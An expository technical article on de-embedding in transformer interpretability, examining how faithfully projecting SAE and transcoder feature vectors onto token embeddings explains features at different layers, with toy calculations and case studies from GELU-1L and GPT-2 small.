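# De-embedding: whether projecting residual-stream features onto token embeddings explains them faithfully at each layer

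## What de-embedding computes and what is claimed for it

De-embedding is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. It is a quick way to find out which words activate a feature in a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that seems to stand for something, such as Polish surnames. Researchers take the dot product of the feature's vector with the vector that the model stores for each entry in its vocabulary, then look at the entries with the highest products. The calculation uses only the model's weights, so it doesn't require running the model or collecting text.

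De-embedding is fast, but its product leaves out the layers of computation, possibly many, between the vocabulary and a feature. How well the list of words explains the feature therefore depends on the feature's layer and on how one interprets the numbers.

### The residual stream and its features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary the model has learned an embedding, a vector of d numbers. These vectors form the columns of the embedding matrix W_E, which has d rows and as many columns as there are tokens. (Some papers store the embeddings as rows, which changes the notation and nothing else.)

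Each token position starts with the embedding of its token plus, in many models, a vector that encodes the position. Each layer then has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions. It consists of several heads, each with a QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from them. The MLP sublayer, a small feedforward network, then processes each position on its own. Before each sublayer, LayerNorm rescales the input to a standard size.

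Both sublayers add their output to what is already there. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, build their whole account of the transformer on it. At any depth, the stream splits into

x = token embedding + position vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far.

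De-embedding concerns the first term of this sum. That term reaches a feature along the direct path, which consists only of residual connections.

Features need a word of explanation too. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the usual reason: a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it has to pack them on top of one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to unpack them. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector f_enc, a decoder vector f_dec and a bias b. For an input x, the feature's activation is

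z = ReLU(f_enc · x + b),

where ReLU turns negative values into zero (some SAEs use a similar function). The SAE then adds up the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, to approximate x.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input, so that a wide, sparse network can replace a dense one. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them about as interpretable as SAEs.

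### The formula

Take a feature vector f, a direction whose dot product with the residual stream gives the strength of the feature. Its de-embedding is

W_E^T f,

a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. Each entry, or token score, is the dot product of f with that token's embedding.

In a toy example, three tokens have the two-dimensional embeddings A = (2, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 3), and the feature is f = (1, 0.5). Token A ranks first with a score of 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2. B scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and C scores 0 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

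It does so even though B is closer to f in direction. The cosine with f is 0.95 for B, 0.89 for A and 0.45 for C. A dot product depends on length as well as direction, and C scores the same as B only because its embedding is long. This is appropriate for de-embedding, since a longer embedding does add more to the feature's dot product. But a high score doesn't prove that the feature represents the token in the model.

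Now suppose the attention sublayer adds (0, −2) at a position that holds token A. The stream there becomes (2, −2), and its dot product with f falls to 1, the sum of 2 from the token and −1 from attention. The token score is still 2, which correctly gives the token's contribution but no longer equals the whole dot product.

The size of a score can be misleading, even where nothing else has written to the residual stream. The bias b sets a threshold, so a token with a positive score may not activate the feature. Embeddings also tend to share a common component, which adds the same amount to every token's score. Neither affects the ranking of the tokens, which is one reason researchers usually work with the top of the list rather than the scores themselves.

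On a real model, the highest-scoring tokens can form a clear pattern. For one transcoder feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that they were `oglu`, `owsky`, `zyk`, `chenko` and `kowski`, and concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. That label takes some judgement, because `oglu` is a Turkish ending and `chenko` is a Ukrainian one.

### Which vector to project

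An SAE or transcoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of the same dimension, so the de-embedding formula can be applied to either, including the wrong one. The encoder vector determines when the feature activates, because the activation is computed from its dot product with the input. The decoder vector is what the feature adds to the output when it is active. Liu and Deng treat these as separate operations, reading and writing, and argue that a feature can be interpretable on one side but not the other.

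The encoder vector is therefore the right one to project to find which tokens trigger a feature. The dot product of a decoder vector with a token embedding measures only their similarity. It doesn't correspond to any step in the model's computation, because the embedding enters before the feature is computed and the decoder vector is output afterward.

The decoder vector does have a place in a closely related formula. Dunefsky and colleagues write the contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one as

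z_earlier × (f_dec, earlier · f_enc, later).

The activation z_earlier depends on the text, while the dot product in brackets is fixed once training ends. De-embedding is presented as a relative of this calculation. It treats a token as a very early feature that is either present or absent, with an "activation" of 1 when present, and uses the token's embedding in place of the decoder vector. The later feature is still represented by its encoder vector.

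Confusing the two vectors may do little harm in practice if they are close, and Liu and Deng report high alignment between them in the SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. That is an empirical result about those SAEs and may not hold elsewhere. It is especially doubtful for a transcoder, because its encoder works on the MLP's input while its decoder writes the MLP's output.

There is some evidence against projecting onto input embeddings at all. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares several ways of turning a feature into a list of tokens, varying both the SAE matrix and the vocabulary matrix. According to Liu and Deng, the pairing with the input embedding did worse, even in models that use one matrix for input and output. The comparison was small, though. It used one feature per SAE, for a total of 140, with 64 from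 Llama-3.1 8B, 52 from Gemma-2 2B and 24 from GPT-2 small. It also averaged over features from all depths, so a method that did well in the first few layers and badly in the rest would score worse overall, which is the pattern one would expect of de-embedding.

### Why the product does not invert the embedding

De-embedding multiplies a vector f by W_E^T, which, despite the technique's name, does not undo the embedding in the strict sense. That would require finding coefficients, one per token, such that the token embeddings weighted by them add up to f. Because there are far more tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 medium has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 dimensions), infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy this. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of W_E gives the set with the smallest Euclidean norm.

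In the toy vocabulary the difference is easy to see.

| Token | Embedding | Token score | Cosine with f | Pseudo-inverse coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| C | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Weighting the three embeddings by the coefficients in the last column gives back f = (1, 0.5), up to rounding. Weighting them by the token scores gives (5.5, 6), which is much longer than f and points in a different direction. B and C have equal scores, but B's coefficient is more than twice C's. The two methods would agree up to a constant factor only if the embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, meaning that W_E W_E^T was a multiple of the identity matrix, which is not the case in real models.

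Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, faced this choice when expressing all of a transformer's weights in terms of vocabulary items. Their derivation requires a right-inverse, a matrix E' with W_E E' = I, which lets them rewrite any dot product inside the model as a dot product between two vocabulary-sized vectors. They used the transpose instead because people can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and the top of the pseudo-inverse's list turned out to contain little of the information.

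Dar and colleagues measured this with 300 random vectors. For each pair, they compared the true dot product with the dot product after keeping only the 1,000 largest entries of each projected vector. The cosine similarity between the true and truncated values was 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse and 0.83 with the transpose. When they kept many more entries, the pseudo-inverse did better, as it must once nearly all entries are kept. The case for using the transpose as a substitute inverse is therefore practical and holds when few entries are kept.

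De-embedding does not need that case. Dar and colleagues also describe a weight vector as a detector, and testing it on every token embedding shows what it detects. On this view, W_E^T f lists the detector's responses to all the tokens and does not approximate anything. It does not show how to compose the feature from tokens, so it is a mistake to read the top ten tokens as the feature's components.

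### De-embedding and the logit lens

The logit lens, a better-known technique, also produces a ranked list of tokens. A transformer's unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. The logit lens applies W_U to a vector from the middle of the model instead. Researchers can apply it to a feature's decoder vector to see which next tokens the feature makes more likely.

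De-embedding uses the input matrix and the encoder vector to list tokens that would activate the feature, whereas the logit lens lists tokens that the feature promotes. The two lists can look completely different for the same feature. One feature in a small one-layer model fires on the word "is" in phrases such as "It is". Its logit-lens list has "advised", "conceivable" and "recommended" near the top, which are sensible continuations. Its de-embedding list has "is" in first place, at least when ignoring the LayerNorm before the MLP.

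The distinction blurs in models with tied embeddings, which use the same matrix for input and output. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 have tied embeddings, but Llama 3.1 does not. With tied embeddings, the two lists differ only because the encoder and decoder vectors differ and because of the normalisation before the output. If the two vectors are nearly the same, the lists are too, and the de-embedding is in effect a logit lens.

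Liu and Deng counted the features at each layer whose top tokens form a coherent group, meaning that the tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings and that a few of them dominate the scores. In both Gemma-2 models, the share of such features was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, whether they paired the encoder with the input embedding or the decoder with the unembedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the share for the encoder pairing started very high and was negligible after the first third of the layers, while the share for the decoder pairing started near zero and climbed to over 50% at the last layer.

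The late rise in Gemma's de-embeddings probably comes from the output side. The tokens form a tidy group because the feature promotes them, and they also show up in the input projection because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Comparing two model families with different SAEs can't settle this. Still, there is reason to suspect that a tidy de-embedding in a late layer of a tied model describes what the feature promotes rather than what activates it.

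### The claim that it works for any residual-stream feature

The transcoder researchers and a fourth colleague named de-embedding in a set of case studies published earlier in 2024. They wrote that the process works for any feature in the residual stream, including features just before an attention sublayer, features just before an MLP, and features at different layers of a multi-layer model. But they also remarked that a feature in layer 48 of a gigantic transformer would probably not make sense in terms of the original embeddings.

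"Works" can mean several things here, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

- *Algebra*: the token score equals the term that the token's embedding contributes to f · x through the direct path. This follows from the fact that the residual stream is a sum, and it holds at every depth, provided that f really is a fixed vector and that one treats the rescaling in LayerNorm as constant.
- *Explanation*: the top tokens describe what the feature responds to. This is an empirical matter and can be true of one feature and false of its neighbour.
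- *Causation*: the score is the amount by which the token raises the feature when the model runs. This is a claim about an intervention, and one has to specify what changes and what stays fixed.

The toy vocabulary shows how the algebra can be correct while the token list misdescribes the feature. Suppose the first MLP adds (−2, 0) at every position with token A and nothing at positions with B. In the next layer, the stream at a position with A is (0, 0), so the feature's dot product there is 0. At a position with B it is 1.5. A's score is still 2, which is correct as the direct-path term. But the feature responds to B and not to A, so the top token is the wrong description, and adding A to the text does not activate the feature. Conversely, if the first MLP strengthens the feature's response to exactly the tokens that already score highest, the list will describe the feature well even though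 the direct path supplies only a small part of the activation.

Papers sometimes conflate these readings. Dunefsky and colleagues define a de-embedding vector as containing the "direct effect" of each token's embedding on the feature, then say that the top tokens reveal the feature's general behaviour. The definition describes algebra in causal terms, but the claim about general behaviour is an explanation and needs separate support.

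Later work gives that support for only some features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) tests WeightLens, a method that derives descriptions of transcoder features from the weights and then validates them. It produced validated, input-independent descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama, with the clearest token-level structure in the early layers. These figures are modest for a claim about any feature in the residual stream.

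There is less evidence about causation. Liu and Deng switched off features with coherent token lists and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. In 88–100% of pairs, the logit changed more than it did for the matched control feature. But switching a feature off removes what it writes, so this experiment tests the logit-lens projection, and they acknowledge that it is the wrong test for the encoder–embedding projection. Testing a de-embedding would require changing the token and measuring the feature's activation. They also had a language model judge whether the top tokens belong together, for both projections, and its judgments agreed closely with their automatic criterion. This shows that the lists are coherent, but not that they are faithful to what the model computes.

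### The 2024 case studies

The original evidence for de-embedding comes from two small models, GELU-1L with one layer and GELU-2L with two. Neel Nanda trained them on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Both have 512 dimensions in the residual stream, 1,024 neurons in each MLP, eight attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. A de-embedding in these models is a list of 48,262 scores. One matrix product computes all of these scores, while getting comparable numbers by experiment would take a separate intervention for each token.

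The SAEs have 16,384 features each. From these the researchers picked five, four in GELU-1L and one in GELU-2L:

- a feature that fires mostly on the token `('` in code;
- the "It is" feature;
- a feature for `'t`, as in "doesn't";
- a feature for "is" in passages about theology or politics;
- in the two-layer model, a feature for the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary.

They called their selection of features relatively unprincipled, and they reported every case they started. The project was a two-week sprint. Five features out of tens of thousands are enough to show that a method sometimes works and to reveal some ways it fails, but too few to establish how often it does either.

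The SAEs in the case studies worked on activations inside or after the MLP, so their encoder vectors did not belong to the residual stream that the MLP receives. To get a vector they could de-embed, the researchers first carried each feature back through the MLP by taking a gradient at a particular input. The product with the token embeddings is exact, but the vector is approximate, so an odd token near the top of a list may come from either the model or the approximation.

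## Pre-attention features: exact token scores that depend on where attention looks

A feature can read the residual stream at several points in each layer. The simplest case is a feature that reads it just before the first attention sublayer, when the stream holds only what the model has looked up in its embedding tables.

### What the first attention sublayer receives

In GPT-2, which follows the standard design in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), the first attention sublayer receives the token embedding plus a position vector. If token t stands at position i, with embedding e_t and position vector p_i, then a feature f that reads the stream here gets

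f · x = f · e_t + f · p_i.

The first term is the exact token score. The second is the same for every token at position i, so it can't change their ranking, but it can affect whether the feature activates. In the toy vocabulary from the previous section, with f = (1, 0.5), a position vector of (−1, 0) gives a position term of −1, which lowers the scores of A, B and C from 2, 1.5 and 1.5 to 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the feature's bias is −0.8, only A activates it at this position, whereas all three tokens would activate it at a position whose vector was zero.

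Since the input is a sum of entries from two tables, one can list every possible input vector. An informal research note from 2024, *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, did this for GPT-2 small and an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on stretches of 128 tokens. With about 50,000 tokens and 128 positions, there are some 6.4 million possible inputs. For each feature, the two researchers averaged the activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest average as a measure of how positional the feature was. Only about 50 features scored high. Each fires over a certain range of positions, almost regardless of the token. The rest respond to tokens, and hardly any feature mixes the two.

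In this SAE, the de-embedding almost completely explains what activates a token feature, but it is useless for the 50 positional features. The calculation still returns a ranked list of tokens for a positional feature. The scores should be nearly equal, but someone who looks only at the top ten tokens won't notice. For these features, the useful product is f · p_i, which gives one score per position.

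The position term can also make a good token feature fire on the wrong token. At positions beyond the 128 the SAE was trained on, a feature for arrows such as `->` also fired on the token `leep`. The token score of `leep` is the same at every position, so the position term must have caused this. Within the training range, the SAE had learned to keep that term from interfering, which is easier in GPT-2 because its token embeddings and position vectors lie in roughly orthogonal subspaces.

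Most current models don't add position vectors to the token embeddings. They use rotary position encoding, which acts inside the attention heads. Each head computes a query vector for the position that attends and a key vector for each position it could attend to, and rotary encoding rotates these vectors by an angle that depends on the position. The first attention sublayer therefore receives the token embedding alone, and f · x is exactly the token score. Position still affects these models by changing where the heads attend.

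These token scores are exact at the point where there is least to explain. Before the first attention sublayer, the residual stream at a position contains no information about the neighbouring tokens, so no feature there can depend on context. One could also find out what activates such a feature by trying every token.

### Normalisation can change the order

An attention head reads the stream only after LayerNorm, for which Ferrando and colleagues give the formula

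LN(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Llama 2 and many other recent models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

Most of this causes no problem for a token list. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, so one can build them into f once, and β adds the same amount to every score. The divisor does cause a problem because it depends on the input. The table applies RMSNorm without γ to the toy vocabulary, first to the token embeddings alone and then with the position vector (−1, 0) added.

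| Token | Token score | Score divided by root mean square | Score plus position term | The same, divided by root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

Dividing each score by the root mean square of the token's embedding puts B ahead of A and drops C to less than half of B's score. The division removes the embedding's length and leaves its direction, so the tokens are now ranked by their cosine with f. A long embedding therefore gives a token no advantage when the feature reads the stream after normalisation.

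The position vector adds the same amount to every token's score, but it also changes the divisor by a different factor for each token, which in this example gives A the highest score again. In a model like GPT-2, a feature that reads the normalised stream can therefore have a different token ranking at each position.

Researchers often leave the divisor out of their analysis. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) ignores layer normalisation because, up to a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. This is reasonable when the question is which parts of the stream matter on one text, since all the parts at a position share the same scaling. But de-embedding compares 50,000 tokens that could stand at the same position, and each token makes a different input with its own divisor.

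The issue affects the best-known de-embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on MLP inputs taken after LayerNorm, so the encoder vectors are meant for normalised vectors, but the formula W_E^T f multiplies them by raw embeddings. When tracing circuits, they rescale each feature vector by a constant estimated from the length of the residual stream before and after normalisation. This constant is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the order of a token list. Normalising each embedding separately could reorder the list of Polish surname endings, but the list may well remain recognisable, since the five related tokens at the top are unlikely to be there because of their embeddings' lengths alone.

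For the first attention sublayer of a model with rotary encoding, normalising every embedding before taking the dot product makes the scores exact for features that take the normalised stream as input. This adds negligible computation. It matters more when the embeddings vary more in length. The toy vocabulary exaggerates the effect, because its longest embedding is about twice as long as its shortest.

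### The token list of an OV circuit

A head copies information from earlier positions, so a feature that reads the stream after attention depends on more than its own token. De-embedding extends to these other tokens with one more matrix. The head's output at position j is

Σ_i a_ij W_OV x_i,

where the sum runs over all positions up to j, a_ij is the attention weight that position j gives to position i, and W_OV is the matrix of the OV circuit. The contribution of position i to a feature f is therefore

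f · (a_ij W_OV x_i) = a_ij × (W_OV^T f) · x_i.

On the right-hand side the matrix has moved from the token to the feature. The vector W_OV^T f is a pre-attention feature vector in its own right, and researchers call this step pulling the feature back through the head. The step involves no approximation, because the OV circuit is linear. In the first layer x_i is a token embedding, perhaps with a position vector, and one can project the new vector onto the vocabulary as before:

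W_E^T W_OV^T f.

Each entry is the amount that a token would add to the feature if the head gave it all of its attention. (The caveats about position vectors and the divisor apply here too, since the head reads the normalised stream.)

Suppose a head in the toy example swaps the two coordinates of its input. Then W_OV^T f is (0.5, 1), and the OV token scores are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 3 for C. Token C, which tied for the lowest score at the feature's own position, would now raise the feature most from another position. These scores correctly give each token's effect if the head attends only to it, but they don't show how much attention it gets. If the head gives 90% of its attention to an A and 10% to a C, A contributes 0.9 and C only 0.3.

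Elhage and colleagues introduced this separation. A head's attention weights depend on both the position that attends and the positions it could attend to. Once an attention weight is fixed, the effect on the output depends only on the source token, so a single list applies to every text and every destination.

*RoVE* (2026) points out that rotary encoding makes the attention pattern depend on the distance between two positions and on their tokens, but leaves the OV circuit as one fixed matrix. *RoVE* proposes a variant that also rotates the copied information, which gives the OV circuit a different effective matrix at each distance. A feature in such a model would need a separate OV token list for each distance.

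### Why the QK circuit has no single list

The natural next step would be a second list for the QK circuit, showing which tokens the head attends to. No such list exists. Before the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that add up to 1, the attention score between a destination j and a source i is

x_j^T W_QK x_i / √d_h,

where d_h is the dimension of the head. This takes two tokens. Substituting the embeddings gives the matrix W_E^T W_QK W_E, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For GELU-1L, the one-layer model from the case studies, that is 48,262 squared, or about 2.3 billion entries.

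Fixing the destination token gives an ordinary list of sources. In the toy vocabulary, let W_QK be the identity matrix and omit the division by √d_h. From a position with token A, the scores are 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. From a position with token C, they are 0 for A, 3 for B and 9 for C. Each destination has its own ranking, and an average over destinations would describe none of them.

Even a score for a pair of tokens doesn't determine how much attention the source gets. The softmax normalizes over all sources, so the same score can give a source nearly all the attention in one text and almost none in another. Attention also depends on position. GPT-2's first layer gives more attention to nearby positions whatever the tokens are. In the two-layer model GELU-2L, one first-layer head's score for attending from `'` to `':` dropped steeply once the two were more than one token apart.

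In the case studies, the researchers handled this by first using the OV lists and some sample texts to find token pairs that might matter, then computing attention scores for only those pairs.

### The heads of GELU-1L

Direct score attribution, used to choose heads, takes the dot product of each component's output with the feature vector. For an attention head, this score can be split by source token to show how much each token in a particular text contributed through that head. The results on GELU-1L range from very clear lists to uninterpretable ones.

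The clearest list is head 4's for the feature that represents "is" in passages about theology or politics. On sample texts, the head drew on tokens such as `ism` (as in "fundamentalism"), `spirit` and `Plato`. The top tokens in its OV list were `mythology`, `soul`, `urrection`, `existential`, `Death` and `Divine`. The token's own embedding accounts for "is", and head 4 supplies the topic. Head 0's list for the "It is" feature was equally clear, with three variants of "it" as its top three tokens.

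The list and the sample text agree partly by construction, because a source token's attribution is its attention weight times its OV score, so a token that contributes a lot to some text must have a reasonably high OV score. The list also covers the rest of the vocabulary, and it is impressive that the top of a list of 48,262 tokens falls within one field of meaning when the researchers chose none of those words.

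The feature for `('` in code shows that a token with a high OV score can still contribute little if it receives little attention. Head 0 contributed to this feature through tokens that open strings and lists, which filled its OV list. The single quotation mark `'` also had a high OV score, but it contributed little in the sample text because of the QK circuit. From the position of `('`, the attention score before the softmax was 51.15 for `'` and 63.86 for `':`, another token in the same text.

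How much that matters depends on whether the published scores are already divided by √d_h. If they are, the gap of 12.71 means that `':` received about 330,000 times as much attention. If they aren't, the gap has to be divided by 8 first (assuming the usual 64 dimensions per head in a model of this size), and the ratio is only about 5. Either way, the OV list alone would have been misleading about the two tokens.

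Head 3 had a stranger list for the same feature. Many closing brackets, such as `})`, ranked high, and on a sample text the head did draw on one of them. But the top token was `Illustration`, which had no apparent effect on the feature when the researchers put it into a few prompts. They suspected the linear approximation that had carried the feature back through the MLP. That is a good candidate, and if the resulting vector is off, the list is wrong about the head. But they hadn't looked at the QK circuit for this feature, and the head may simply not attend to `Illustration` in those prompts, in which case the list is right and the token just has no effect there.

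With "it is" and head 1, all of the top twenty tokens were hard to interpret, including `stitial` and `undes`. The researchers tested these two by placing them before "it is", and the odd results turned out to be real.

| Prompt | Feature activation |
|---|---|
| "then it is" | 1.390 |
| "stitial it is" | 1.521 |
| " undes it is" | 1.626 |
| ", it is" | 1.733 |

Both tokens raised the feature above its value with "then", which the texts that activate it most would not have suggested. This is only weak evidence that head 1 caused the increase, because "then" is the only point of comparison and changing the first word affects every head.

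The comma did better than either of them, and the feature tends to fire after punctuation. On sample texts, head 1 also drew slightly on punctuation marks. But the full stop ranked only 9,097th in the head's list, even though adding one before "It is" raised the activation from 1.820 to 1.903.

This may not be an outright failure of the list. Rank 9,097 out of 48,262 is still in the top fifth, so the full stop's score could well be positive. The full stop could also have a middling OV score but receive high attention, since common punctuation marks may get attention that `stitial` never does. Some of the increase of 0.083 may have nothing to do with what head 1 copies from a full stop, because adding a token at the start also moves the other two along by one position and gives every head something new to attend to. The list does fail as a description, because anyone reading the top twenty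 tokens would have missed the one regularity about punctuation that the sample texts show.

### Why exactness ends after the first layer

At the second layer's attention sublayer, the stream also contains the outputs of the first layer's attention and MLP, which depend on the text. The same token at the same position can therefore have quite different vectors in different texts, and a list with one number per token can't show the difference. The token score still gives the direct-path term exactly, but no longer the whole dot product.

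Before the first attention sublayer of GPT-2 small, there are about 50,000 possible inputs at any given position. One layer later, the stream at the tenth position can depend on all ten tokens, which allows about 10^47 combinations. In the 2024 research note, first-layer features were checked against every possible input, but nobody can do that for this many combinations.

The OV lists are no longer exact, for the same reason. The derivation above holds for any x_i, and W_OV^T f is still the correct vector to use. But the source position now contains sublayer outputs as well as its token embedding, so the list covers only the part of the copied information that comes directly from the embedding. Earlier components also affect which positions the head attends to. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that a component can affect a later feature through both the QK and OV circuits of a head, with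 very nonlinear effects, and they treat the attention weights as fixed to proceed. The normalisation divisor also depends on the context, so normalising each embedding in advance no longer gives the right number.

A de-embedding is exact only if nothing has been added to the token embedding before the feature reads it, which depends on the architecture as well as the layer number. In most models the first MLP runs after the first attention sublayer and reads its output. In the Pythia models the two run in parallel, and both read the stream as it was at the start of the layer. Pythia also uses rotary encoding, which adds no position vector to the stream, so its first MLP receives only the normalised token embedding. De-embedding with normalised embeddings is therefore exact for a feature that reads this input, whereas in GPT-2 it would leave out the attention term.

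The features also change around this point. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a 2026 study of 3.5 million SAE features in five models, examines those that activate on one vocabulary item and its variants, the kind that a token list describes best. They are concentrated in layer 0, with a sharp transition in the early layers of GPT-2 small. Some of this concentration is expected, since an SAE that sees only token embeddings and position vectors has little else to represent. But it fits the algebra, in that token lists are most accurate in the same layer that has the most single-token features.

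## Pre-MLP features in the first layer: the token's own term and what attention adds

In GPT-2 and many other models, the first MLP receives the residual stream after the first attention sublayer has added its output. A feature that takes this input, such as the encoder vector of a first-layer transcoder, can therefore respond to earlier tokens as well as the current one. De-embedding measures only the current token's direct contribution through the residual stream, so it omits whatever the current and earlier tokens contribute through attention.

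### What the first MLP receives

If token t stands at position j, the stream just before the first MLP is

m_j = e_t + p_j + Σ_h Σ_i a_ij^h W_OV^h x_i + c.

The double sum runs over all heads h and all positions i up to j, x_i is what the heads read at position i (the normalised embedding and position vector), and c is the bias of the attention sublayer. Models with rotary encoding have no p_j. The dot product with a feature vector f is

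f · m_j = f · e_t + f · p_j + Σ_h Σ_i a_ij^h ((W_OV^h)^T f) · x_i + f · c.

The first term is the token score. The terms with p_j and c don't depend on which token is at the position. The double sum, which de-embedding leaves out, is what attention adds. Each source token contributes its OV score multiplied by the attention it receives.

Everything in the formula except the attention weights comes from the model's parameters. GELU-1L has eight heads, so one direct list and eight OV lists, each with 48,262 scores, cover every contribution a token can make to a feature. The sum is exact up to the LayerNorm divisor, which all its terms share.

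### A ranking that attention reverses

This example uses the toy vocabulary again, with f = (1, 0.5) and the head that swaps the two coordinates. The head's OV scores are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 3 for C. Its W_QK is the identity matrix, so a token attends most to tokens whose embeddings have a large dot product with its own. The text begins with A C, and the third token can be A, B or C. The table leaves out position vectors and normalisation.

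| Third token | Token score | Added from the first two positions | Added from its own position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 3.02 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.94 | 0.32 | 3.76 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 |

A has the highest token score but the lowest total. This is because A gives 99% of its attention to the two As, which have the lowest OV score, while C divides its attention between the two Cs. With a bias of −3.5, the feature activates on B and C but not on A.

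Attention can reorder the candidates for a position only if the amount it adds depends on which candidate is there. In this example it does, because the third token affects where the head attends and supplies some of what the head copies. A head that always attends to the previous position would add the same amount to all three candidates and leave their order unchanged.

Such a head can still reverse the order of two tokens when they appear in different texts. If the swapping head attended only to the previous position, B would total 4.5 after a C, while A would total 3 after another A. A direct list is therefore better at showing which token would activate a feature most at a given place in a text than at showing which texts activate it.

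### A head that attends to its own position

A head can attend to the position it writes to. The current token then reaches the feature by two routes, the direct path and the head. Leaving out normalisation, its total contribution is

(f + Σ_h a_jj^h (W_OV^h)^T f) · e_t,

whereas the token score contains only f · e_t. In the toy example, C gains 1.50 through its own position, which doubles its contribution. None of this appears in the direct list.

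One can't simply add the extra vector to f, because the weight a_jj^h changes with the text. The exception is the first position, where a head can attend only to the token itself, so the weight is always 1. This exception is of little use in the many models that put a special start marker there.

Something like this happens in at least one of the four GELU-1L case studies, and probably in three. For the feature that represents "is" in passages about theology or politics, head 0 tends to attend from "is" to itself, and forms of "to be" also fill that head's OV list. For the `'t` feature, head 1 contributes slightly through `'t`, which ranks 35th in its OV list. Head 0 also contributes to the `('` feature through `('`, apparently the one at the current position.

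In these cases the omission hardly affects the description, since the head and the direct path respond to the same tokens. It matters more for judging whether a feature depends on context. A large contribution from attention isn't enough to show that it does, because some or all of that contribution may come from the current token. Finding out requires splitting the attention term by source position. On one text with `'t`, all the tokens other than the start marker contributed only 0.34 through attention, although a later intervention suggested that attention does matter for this feature.

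### The direct-path lists in GELU-1L

The expected token ranks first in the direct list for each of the four GELU-1L features, but the rest of each list is more informative. The vectors behind the lists are approximate because the researchers had to map each feature back through the MLP.

For the `('` feature, the high-scoring tokens included ह, a Hindi character with no evident connection to Python code. When the researchers put ह into a prompt, the feature responded to it, though less than to `('`. They recorded the feature's score before the bias and the ReLU, so the test shows that ह raises the score, but not how far the feature gets past the threshold.

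The texts that activate the feature most did not show the feature's response to ह. They came from a sample of 1.6 million tokens of web text and code, where Hindi is presumably rare, while the direct list covers the whole vocabulary. The researchers suspected that the embedding of ह might resemble that of `('`, but other tokens resemble `('` more closely and don't trigger the feature. They left open whether the feature stands for both tokens or the response to ह is an unwanted side effect.

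The later paper *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a similar discovery made by running the model. It describes an agent that tries candidate tokens in short, fixed templates and records a feature's activation. For one layer-6 feature, the strongest token was `endforeach`, a PHP keyword that didn't occur in any of the available corpus examples. Testing tokens directly avoids the approximation in the GELU-1L vectors but takes more computation.

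The direct list for the "it is" feature has `is` first and `are` second. The feature fired at 0.151 on the ungrammatical prompt ". It are", compared with 1.903 on ". It is". So `are` does activate the feature, but only 8% as strongly as `is`, despite ranking second among 48,262 tokens.

The misspellings `wont` and `didnt` rank high in the `'t` list, as do `not` and `Not`. In sample texts, the feature also fires on "dont" and "didnt" at lower activations. Because `'t` almost never appears without "don", "can" or "won" before it, its occurrences in ordinary text don't show whether the feature needs that earlier token. But `didnt` contains the whole contraction in a single token, which suggests that the feature doesn't need one. When the researchers put `dont` after "The quick brown fox", the feature's score before the bias was 2.52, compared with −0.64 for `eat`.

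The direct list for the theological and political "is" feature correctly consists of `is` followed by other forms of "to be". The "it is" feature also has `is` at the top of its direct list, with `are` just below. The first feature fires in passages about religion or politics, and the second fires after "it". The main weakness of direct lists is that their top tokens don't show this difference, which lies entirely in what attention adds.

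### Surname endings and blind case studies in GPT-2 small

First-layer transcoder features are an easier case because their encoder vectors are already in the MLP's input space and need no gradient. One such feature in GPT-2 small is for mainly Polish surnames. Endings such as `kowski` and `owsky` nearly always follow the beginning of a name, so the token largely determines what comes before it. As with `'t`, a coherent token list doesn't show whether the feature also needs the earlier part of the word. Putting `kowski` after an unrelated word would be a simple test.

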